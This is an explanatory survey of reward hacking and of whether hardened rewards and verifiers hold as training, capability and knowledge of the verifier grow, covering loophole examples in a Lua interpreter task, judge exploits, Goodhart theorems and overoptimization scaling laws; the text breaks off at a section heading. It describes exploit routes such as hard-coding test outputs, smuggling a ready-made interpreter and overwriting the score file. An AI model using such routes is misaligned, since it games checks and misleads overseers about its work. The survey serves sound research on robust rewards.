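# Whether hardened rewards stay hard under stronger optimization

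## What a hardened reward is and what counts as stronger optimization

In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule gives each of an AI system's actions a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Lambert (2025) uses a thermostat as an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models. The thermostat reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches at random, but over many episodes it settles on a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is the text the model writes in reply, and the policy is the model itself.

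No program can directly measure most of what developers want from language models, such as helpful answers or working software. Developers therefore train on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true objective. When a model learns to exploit the difference between the two, developers repair the reward. It is unclear whether such repairs give lasting protection or only delay the next exploit as training lengthens and models become more capable.

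### A coding task and its loophole

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write software, includes the task of building an interpreter for the programming language Lua, which is a program that runs programs written in Lua. A simplified version, used here as an example, gives the agent a description of the language and twenty sample programs with their correct outputs. A verifier, the program that checks the work and assigns the reward, runs the agent's interpreter on those twenty samples and awards 1 if every output matches and 0 otherwise. The developers want an interpreter that runs any Lua program, but the reward only measures whether it produces the correct outputs for those twenty.

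An agent can therefore earn full reward with a program that recognizes the twenty samples and prints their stored outputs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the mismatch as a proxy gap,

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y),$$

where x is the task, y the output, r* the true objective and r̃ the proxy. For the program with stored answers, r* is 0 and r̃ is 1, so the gap is −1. The example also shows why automatic tests are still proxies, however objective they look. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, puts passing tests in the same class as user ratings: one stands in for working code, the other for helpful conversation.

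Storing the answers is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. The flaw that lets stored answers earn a high reward, a verifier that only ever runs twenty known programs, is called a loophole. Neither term implies intent, because training reinforces whatever scored well, and an output can score well by accident.

Researchers also use "reward hacking" to describe the course of optimization rather than a single bad output. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training against automatic checkers, applies this definition to two moments in a training run. Hacking has occurred if the expected proxy reward is higher at the later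 moment and the expected true reward is lower. By that standard, a model that stores answers in 5% of its outputs from the first day is not yet hacking its reward, as long as its correctness keeps improving too. To keep the two senses separate when reading evidence, it helps to use "overoptimization" for the stage at which the proxy still rises while the true objective falls.

Reward hacking starts from a score that tracks quality, at least at first. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives the contrasting example of a reward equal to the true one with its sign flipped. Optimizing it would ruin performance, but that would hardly count as hacking, because the score was never a reasonable stand-in for the true reward.

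### Ways to harden the task

Hardening means changing a reward or its surroundings so that loopholes are fewer or harder to use. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses the word in a way that also implies developers patch the verifier before exploits turn up in the wild.

The obvious repair to the Lua task is to leave the agent the twenty samples for practice and grade it on hidden tests, which are programs it has never seen. A table of stored answers then earns nothing. Hidden tests also have gaps. Lua's assert command must halt a program when a condition is false, but if every hidden program is supposed to run to its end, an interpreter whose assert never halts anything will pass them all. Zeng, Liu and Lin therefore include programs that must stop with an error. They also grade tasks of this family on altered versions of official language test suites,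 because those suites are public and an agent could have memorized the expected outputs.

None of this helps if the agent's code can reach the grader. The verifier has to run the interpreter, and during that run the agent's code could read the expected outputs from disk or overwrite the file that holds the score. Developers isolate the grader by copying the agent's files into a separate environment and running them there without access to the expected outputs or the score file.

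An agent can sometimes cheat without tampering with the tests. For example, it can bundle an existing Lua interpreter with its own files and use it to run every program. To catch this, developers can add a judge, a second language model that reads the submission and decides whether the agent did the work. Judges have loopholes too. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies judges of mathematical answers that can accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. The standard remedy is to collect outputs that fooled the judge, label them wrong, train the judge on them, and then attack it again. Unlike setting a file permission, this training makes the judge less likely to accept outputs that resemble known attacks. How well it works against unfamiliar attacks has to be tested.

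Developers can also require a solution to pass several checks. In the *Multi-step SWE* tasks that ask an agent to speed up an existing library, the reward is r = c · v, where c is 1 only if the outputs are still correct and v is 1 only if the code beats a reference speed. Failing either check makes the reward zero. A second check adds less protection the more its errors overlap with the first's. Two checks that each wrongly accept 10% of exploits together accept 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if both accept the same exploits.

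Hardening a verifier can also make it reject legitimate solutions. A verifier that rejects everything has no loopholes but is useless for training. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier hackable if an agent can reach the target reward without satisfying the instruction. In its procedure, one model attacks the verifier and another proposes a patch, which is kept only if known legitimate solutions still pass and a new honest attempt at the task still succeeds.

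### Three kinds of optimization pressure

Whether a hardened reward stays hard to exploit depends on the optimization pressure it faces, meaning how strongly a process selects outputs for reward. This pressure can grow in largely unrelated ways.

**More search or training by the same policy.** The simplest form of search is best-of-n, which samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose no honest attempt at the Lua interpreter passes yet, but one sample in a hundred passes by storing the answers. Any batch with at least one cheat then yields a cheat, so going from one sample to 100 raises the chance of selecting one from 1% to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The model has gained no new ability or information.

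Training does something similar but keeps the gains, since each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely. Its progress depends on two rates. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs of a given kind that the verifier accepts. If developers submit the same fake answer to 200 problems and the verifier accepts it on 20, the rate is 10%. The other rate is how often the policy produces that kind of output. Lyu and colleagues call the product of the two rates exposure and base their account of training on it. A pattern that appears in one output per thousand and passes half the time yields one rewarded exploit per 2,000 outputs. A pattern that the policy never produces yields none, even if the verifier would accept it every time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers, states that a verifier's consistent mistake becomes a usable exploit only if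 the policy can produce the output that triggers it.

The usual yardstick for this first kind of pressure is KL divergence, which measures how far a trained policy π has moved from its starting point π₀:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)\right].$$

The divergence is the average increase in log probability, from the starting policy to the trained one, of outputs drawn from the trained policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the starting policy writes a real interpreter half the time and cheats the other half by writing a table of stored answers. If training makes it cheat this way every time and changes nothing else, the divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

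Researchers commonly compute the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula. It gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence rather than its exact value. In the Lua example with n = 100, the formula gives 3.6 nats, while the true figure is about 2.3.

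Developers often set a limit on KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, defines the problem as maximizing the proxy while keeping the divergence below a limit K. But KL is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Gao and colleagues caution against using it to compare search with reinforcement learning, since the two increase KL very differently. A model that starts naming all its variables in French increases its KL a lot and gains no reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can raise the reward a lot and barely increase KL.

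**A more capable policy** is a form of stronger optimization because it can write programs that a weaker one would not produce in a million tries, such as an interpreter that hides its use of a borrowed one well enough to pass a source scan. The rate of producing such programs rises from practically zero to a level that training can amplify. KL divergence does not capture this change because it measures distance from a model's own starting point. A new model may already exploit a reward at zero nats, even if that reward held for its predecessor through the longest training run anyone tried.

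**Optimization is also stronger when the policy has more information about the verifier.** Zeng, Zhong and colleagues separate the effect of information from that of capability by giving the same models different amounts of help. An unhinted attacker gets none, a hinted one receives publicly documented exploits, and a verifier-aware one can read the verifier's source code. In the Lua task, the source code would immediately show that no test checks for errors. Their hardening procedure gives this advantage to a weak attacking model, in the hope that patches for the exploits it finds will also hold against stronger models. This assumes that information can partly substitute for capability. Ordinary training also gives the policy information about the verifier, but slowly, because each reward shows only whether one output passed.

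In practice the three increase together. A new model generation is usually more capable, trains for longer, and may have been trained on write-ups of old exploits. An experiment that raises one pressure and holds the others fixed provides little evidence about the others, and a claim that a reward is "robust to strong attackers" means little unless we know which kind of strength the attackers had.

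### Three possible outcomes

Suppose developers close the stored-answers loophole and continue optimizing. The whole class of exploit may stay closed for good. It may reopen under more optimization, in which case the repair has added a margin, the amount of extra pressure that the hardened reward withstands before it is exploited. Or the model may immediately exploit another gap, in which case the repair has added almost no margin even though the patch itself works perfectly. The outcome can also depend on the type of pressure. The same patch might hold through any amount of further training but fail with the next model.

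Permanent closure is the hardest to establish, because the evidence for it is a lack of successful attacks. If 300 deliberate attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, since at that rate 300 attacks would all fail about one time in twenty. A training run can easily produce more than 300 outputs in two steps. A convincing case requires that attacks keep failing as all three pressures rise, including attacks by a strong model that has the verifier's source code. It also requires a reason why they must fail. For example, a process without permission to write the score file cannot write it unless the system enforcing that permission has a flaw. A judge's record of rejecting every table of stored answers so far provides no comparable guarantee.

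Stopping a run too early can also make a temporary repair look permanent. *Checking the Checkers* describes a rebound, in which hacking fails, subsides and later succeeds, so ending the run before hacking returns will make the repair look successful. The paper distinguishes this pattern from a plateau, where the true reward stalls while the proxy rises, and from divergence, where the true reward falls.

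A hardened reward has gained a margin if the same kind of failure happens again at a higher pressure. The size of the margin is the distance between the two failures, measured in training steps, in n or KL for a fixed policy, in model generations for capability, or in degrees of access for information. Lyu and colleagues hypothesize that exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of rewarded exploits, which would make the step at which it begins inversely proportional to exposure. Retraining a judge to accept stored answers 5% of the time instead of 50% would then make exploitation begin after about ten times as many steps. If this is right, a partial repair postpones the failure and prevents it only if training ends first.

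Displacement is easy to miss because the rate of the patched exploit, which developers are watching, falls to zero. Agents stop storing answers, for example, and start smuggling in a ready-made interpreter. Developers can detect the shift by measuring total exploitation, which is the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts but that fail the true objective. If the patched pattern disappears while the total stays near its old level, or returns to that level at about the same optimization pressure, exploitation has moved. Measuring the total requires a second, better check that plays no part in training. Lyu and colleagues simulate a patch with a rule that rejects one pattern, while a checker hidden from the policy records every other wrong answer that the judge accepts. Outside the laboratory, developers often lack such a check. Rogero argues that agents often escalate when developers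 block one way of cheating, but a list of such incidents can't show how often this happens, because a fix that worked leaves no incident to report.

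## Why an imperfect reward fails under enough optimization, and when it does not

Several mathematical results address whether any repair short of a perfect reward would survive unlimited optimization, which a list of incidents can't show. Almost every imperfect reward has policies that score better on it while doing worse on the true objective. The results differ on how bad those policies can be, and most leave open whether a finite training run would find one.

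### Almost every proxy is hackable in principle

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If no available policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, the proxy is unhackable. Developers can then optimize it without limit and the true reward will never fall, though it might stop improving.

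Whether a proxy reward can be hacked depends heavily on which policies are available. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either always or never clean a given room, this proxy is unhackable, because a plan that scores higher never leaves fewer rooms clean. If the robot can also act at random, the same proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else scores 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0, even though the owner prefers the clean kitchen.

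The main theorem generalizes this. If the available policies include some policy and every slight adjustment of its action probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The proof relies on average reward being linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward can then be pictured as an arrow in the space of those frequencies. If two arrows point in even slightly different directions, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. Keeping only policies that score near the maximum, or that act almost deterministically, doesn't help, because both groups still leave room for such steps.

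Language models sample their outputs at random, and training shifts the probabilities in small steps, so they are roughly the kind of policy the theorem describes. A hidden test suite that ranks their policies even slightly wrongly is therefore hackable. But the definition of hackability counts every change in policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to make that change. Skalse and colleagues caution that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They also prove that for any finite list of policies that differ in behavior, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Developers can't assume that their own proxy is one of these, but restricting what a policy can do may make a proxy unhackable when improving the reward can't.

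### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches the stronger conclusion that the loss can grow without limit. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The proxy includes only some of these attributes. An optimizer that maximizes the proxy takes resources from the omitted attributes until they reach their lowest possible values.

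Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose no attribute can go below zero, the platform starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Shifting resources toward those two raises the total at first, to a peak of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero, but by then the total has fallen to 14.1, lower than at the start.

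Hardening this reward means adding a missing attribute to the proxy. If diversity is added, optimization ends with three attributes at about 5.8 each and well-being at zero, for a total of 17.3. That is below the peak but above the starting point, so the partial repair turns a loss into a gain that further optimization cannot undo. The theorem's unlimited loss requires an omitted attribute that can fall far enough to outweigh all the others, and here well-being cannot fall below zero. Where an attribute can fall that far, omitting just that one is enough to cause unlimited loss. For example, an interpreter written inside a sealed sandbox can at worst be useless, but an agent with access to a company's servers can do much more harm.

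Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that either of two changes to the setup avoids the loss. The first is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this requires protecting things that nobody has listed. The second is to keep replacing the proxy with one built from whichever attributes currently matter most. Each new proxy is reliable only near the state it was built for, so the world must change little between updates. The proof also assumes that the optimizer never wastes resources. Continual hardening resembles the second change, and by this reasoning it works only while developers patch the reward faster than the policy changes.

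### Where the proxy and the true reward part

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the true reward often rises before it falls. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In this account, the action frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and each face is a limit on what any policy can do. Training moves through the solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. In the interior, this also raises the true reward, as long as that direction is less than a right angle from the one that raises the true reward fastest. When training hits a face, it has to slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

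Suppose, for example, that a coding agent can fix x real bugs per task, up to 1, and hard-code the answers to y known tests, up to 3. The proxy is x + y and the true reward is x − y/2. Starting from zero, steepest ascent on the proxy raises x and y equally until both reach 1, where the true reward is 0.5. There are no bugs left to fix, so further training can only add hard-coded answers, and the true reward falls to −0.5 when y = 3.

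Now suppose developers harden the reward so that a hard-coded answer earns 0.1 instead of 1. Training reaches x = 1 when y is only 0.1, and the true reward peaks at 0.95, close to the best possible. Hardening raises the peak and slows the decline after it, but unlimited training ends at −0.5 as before, because hard-coding still earns a small reward. If each hard-coded answer instead loses 0.1, training ends at the true optimum, x = 1 and y = 0, even though the proxy understates the harm fivefold. That proxy is still hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because adding one hard-coded answer along with a fifth of a bug fix raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Training that follows the steepest path never makes that combined change.

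Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true reward drops when a proxy is optimized in small artificial environments such as grid mazes. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled the rewards and isn't an estimate for language models, but it shows that heavily optimizing a wrong proxy often causes no drop.

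They also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward drops. It requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops once the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the original coding example, the angle is about 72°, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit on the first leg and by 1 on the second, so training stops at the corner. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If developers underestimate the angle, the result can be as bad as never stopping.

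The size of an error is also a poor guide to the damage it does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a proxy that is correct except for a small reward on a stepping stone to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 but takes 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 5 per step for waiting at the stepping stone, waiting yields fifty times as much reward per step as reaching the goal.

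Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that correcting the reward on a few transitions may be enough to restore near-optimal behavior. In one of their examples, rewarding average traffic speed can lead vehicles to block highway on-ramps. Their method collects preferences between the optimized policy's behavior and a reference policy's, lowers the proxy reward where it was too high, and optimizes again. It needs several rounds because each correction can change which behavior scores best.

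### Extreme scores and rare exploits

These arguments leave open how quickly selection on a proxy starts to fail, which depends largely on how the proxy's errors are distributed, especially the most extreme ones.

Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The sample with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 scores about 4.6 on average. Value and error contribute equally to that score, so the sample's true value averages about 2.3. With 10,000 samples, it averages about 2.7. The average proxy score of the selected sample is twice its average true value at any sample size, but selecting from more samples still raises the expected true value.

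Now suppose one output in 10,000 contains an exploit that outscores everything else but has a true value of 0, the same as an average output. Best-of-n picks the exploit whenever it appears among the n outputs, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. Then suppose hardening makes the exploit a hundred times rarer.

| Samples (n) | Exploit wins, at 1 in 10,000 | Average true value | Exploit wins, at 1 in 1,000,000 | Average true value |
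|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 0.01% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.1 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 0.0 | 10% | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 0.0 | 63% | 1.3 |

The hardened reward follows the same course, but with 100 times as many samples. It also allows a higher peak, because selection can improve honest responses for longer before the exploit takes over. The repair's hundredfold margin in n amounts to only about 4.6 nats in KL divergence. The hardened reward would look almost flawless in an evaluation that stopped at 10,000 samples.

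A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. If the heavy tail comes from error rather than true value, those policies may be no more useful than the starting one.

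For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that scores above 10,000 on a thousandth of its outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average by about 10 or more. Its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.02 nats. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations. A limit on KL therefore doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors.

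But a policy with a small divergence can still be hard to find. In this example, the starting policy produces a score above 10,000 once in a trillion outputs, so ordinary sampling would almost never find one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these policies are one of many families that score well, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. The theorem is more worrying when a more capable policy, or one that has read the verifier's code, can write such an output directly.

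If errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true value, the conclusion reverses, and loosening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. The independence assumption is essential. In the paper's counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but it varies widely for outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 and is always zero for the rest. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that range with large positive errors. The paper gives the limiting true value as 0, although direct calculation gives 1. Either way, stronger selection eventually stops raising the true value, even though the reward is right on average.

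Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of sequences, and most of the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for adversarial text, but the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise reward by less than 0.03. These models had only 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and no search can cover every possible text. Light tails also don't make a reward model safe, since Gao and colleagues found overoptimization in models of this general kind. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depended on the true value.

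### Whether training reaches the exploit

A bad optimum matters only if training reaches it. A run of 1,000 steps with 500 outputs each produces 500,000 outputs. If the policy's output distribution stays fixed, an exploit that occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs will appear about fifty times, while one that occurs in 1 in 1,000,000 has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once. The hardened reward may well hold up for this run and then fail in one ten times as long. But the distribution changes during training, and training for something else can make an exploit more common, for example if the policy learns to write more code that touches the test files.

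The exploit in the table also outscored every honest answer, which many real exploits don't do. A verifier that awards only 1 or 0 has no extreme scores, so the heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply, and an exploit can at best tie with a correct solution. Suppose the policy solves a task honestly in 20% of outputs and cheats successfully in 1 of 10,000. If best-of-n chooses at random among the passing outputs, it selects a cheat about 0.05% of the time, and raising n doesn't change that share. The exact optimum under a KL penalty also keeps cheats at the same share of passing outputs, because it multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor.

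On a task that the policy solves honestly only once in a million outputs, the same exploit accounts for 99% of the passes. Task difficulty therefore matters as much as how well developers have closed the loophole. A pass/fail verifier could work well on tasks within the policy's ability but reward almost only cheating on harder ones. Training can also depart from the theoretical optimum, for instance if a short exploit is easier to learn than a long solution.

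Bounding the reward is a drawback when the true objective has no natural limit. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If developers clipped its reward, the agent would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the clipping limits.

### How much a safe reward would have to specify

The argument that better optimization must end badly is most ambitious in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider rewards that judge only outcomes, whatever actions led to them, and an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy. A clumsy or random agent is harmless in their model because extreme outcomes take skill to bring about. They ask how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain for a highly skilled agent to be safe, and prove a lower bound:

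$$I(r^{*};\tilde r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

Here V† is the lowest acceptable average true reward, and v is a low level close to what an agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary reward. The divergence compares two coin flips with those probabilities of heads. p_att is the chance that a skilled agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A small p_att makes the bound large because the proxy has to name not only a safe outcome but also fallbacks for the many environments where that outcome is out of reach.

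With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p_att of one in a million, the divergence is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. A large preference dataset could supply that much. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive numbers by arguing that an outcome for a coding agent is an entire history of prompts, data and logs, that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a proxy might need to cover millions or billions of them. The pessimistic conclusion depends on those quantities, which the theorem doesn't establish.

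It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between them. Real repairs often generalize further. For example, a rule against writing to the score file excludes every outcome that begins with overwriting it. Marklund and colleagues agree that developers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but they object that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

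The same paper proves that limited optimization can be useful even with a very poor proxy. For any positive number of bits, under a mild condition, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure do better than an agent that knows nothing. This result, called Goldilocks' Law, doesn't tell developers which level is right, and finding that level requires some measure of the true reward.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* estimates how the right level grows with the data behind a reward. It models responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and gives the designer M pairwise comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. The gain in true reward can't exceed

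$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01, 300,000 comparisons support about 8.7 nats of useful optimization and a gain of up to 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons support 11 nats and 4.7σ. If hardening consists of collecting more labels, the margin therefore grows only logarithmically with the effort. This result also assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the dataset, so a reward model that generalizes well could do better.

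### Exact checks and random errors

Some properties are simple enough for a program to check exactly, which leaves no error to exploit. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 000 to 999. Checking whether the answer matches is a practically perfect proxy if the true objective is a correct final answer. If the objective is sound mathematical reasoning, loopholes remain, because the program checks only the answer and a random guess passes once in a thousand tries.

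The pattern of a verifier's errors can matter more than their number. Consider two verifiers that each reject 10% of correct outputs and accept 10% of the wrong outputs that a policy currently produces. The first accepts wrong outputs at random, independently each time. The second accepts every wrong output that contains a certain phrase, which currently appears in 10% of them, and rejects the rest. A policy that always solves the task earns 0.9 from either verifier. A policy that writes only the phrase earns 0.1 from the first and 1.0 from the second. The second verifier therefore rewards cheating more than solving the task, even though it started with the same false-positive rate as the first.

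Plesner and colleagues tested the effect of random reward errors by training Qwen3 8B, a small language model, on short Python problems with three unit tests each. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and the researchers inverted every test result for a randomly chosen share of the groups, which set the error rate. They then scored the trained model with the correct test results. The model trained without errors scored 0.890. The score stayed within one percentage point of that at error rates up to 20% and fell by about two points at 30%, though the data are consistent with a drop of almost three points even at 20%. Performance fell substantially at error rates of 40% and above.

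The model can learn under this much noise because training reinforces each program according to how its reward compares with the rest of its group. Inverting every reward in a group exactly reverses these comparisons, so if this happens with probability p, the average learning signal is 1 − 2p times the clean one, before the training algorithm limits the size of its updates. At p = 0.2 the signal still has the right direction and 60% of its strength, and at p = 0.5 it is zero.

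Other patterns of error seemed to do more harm. The best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 when the results of individual programs were inverted 10% of the time, although only two runs support that figure. Replacing the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass gave a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, each from a single run. These judges differ in both the number and the pattern of their errors, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

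In the experiments with artificial noise, Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up, so no blind spot persisted. The results support tolerating random mistakes but provide no evidence about a loophole that works every time.

Even random errors can cause problems when a system selects outputs instead of learning from them. If a policy is right 1% of the time, the first verifier above accepts about eleven wrong outputs for every correct one. An agent that can resubmit the same wrong program has a 90% chance of getting it accepted within 22 attempts. Developers could prevent this by storing and reusing the first verdict on each program, but any wrong program accepted the first time would then pass every time.

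## How fast learned reward models fail as optimization grows

The theory explains why the true reward can rise and then fall while the proxy keeps rising, but it doesn't locate the peak for any real reward model. Finding the peak requires a second measure of quality at every stage of optimization, which is too expensive to get from human judges. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a model. Later studies use their setup and formulas.

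### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They scored the results with the gold model, which was not used in the optimization.

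Results for a single question jump around as the number of sampled answers grows, but the average over many questions rises and falls smoothly. One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a 12-million-parameter proxy, was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and both the proxy and the gold model scored it higher than the sponge.

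Gao and colleagues fitted those averages with two formulas. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. If R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly that rate declines. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to ordinary noise in the proxy, which makes selection less effective but never harmful. They attribute β mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. If they are right, hardening a reward model against unfamiliar outputs should mostly lower β.

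The best-of-n formula, chosen using only results up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning had no comparable advance test. It also can't hold at very small divergences, because its slope at zero is infinite.

### Where the gain peaks

The gain peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

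$$d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^{*} = \frac{\alpha^{2}}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^{*} = \beta d^{*}.$$

Suppose α = 1 and hardening cuts β from 1/4 to 1/6. These coefficients are illustrative, not fitted to any model. For best-of-n, the peak moves from d = 2 (4 nats) to d = 3 (9 nats), and the peak gain rises from 1.0 to 1.5.

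| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain before hardening (β = 1/4) | Gain after hardening (β = 1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.38 | 1.44 |
| 24,000,000 | 16.0 | 0.00 | 1.33 |

The repair allows about 150 times as many samples before the gain peaks. A developer could easily miss this improvement in a small test, since the two rewards differ by only 0.12 at n = 10. After the peak, the hardened reward's gain declines so slowly that it stays above 1.0, the original's maximum, until about 14 billion samples. A margin like this may be enough for a developer who only uses best-of-n with a fixed policy.

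Reinforcement learning uses up a margin faster. The coefficients of the two formulas aren't comparable, so this example keeps α = 1 and has hardening cut β by the same one-third, from 1/2 to 1/3. The peak moves from 7.4 nats to about 55, and the peak gain rises from 1.4 to 2.5. At the hardened reward's peak, the original reward's gain has already fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues observed that without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d is roughly proportional to steps and this repair lets training run only about 2.7 times as long before the peak.

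The proxy score doesn't show when the gold score has peaked, because it kept climbing roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a formula that predicted the proxy score well. Adding a KL penalty didn't move the peak. In their runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping early, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

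### What changes the coefficients

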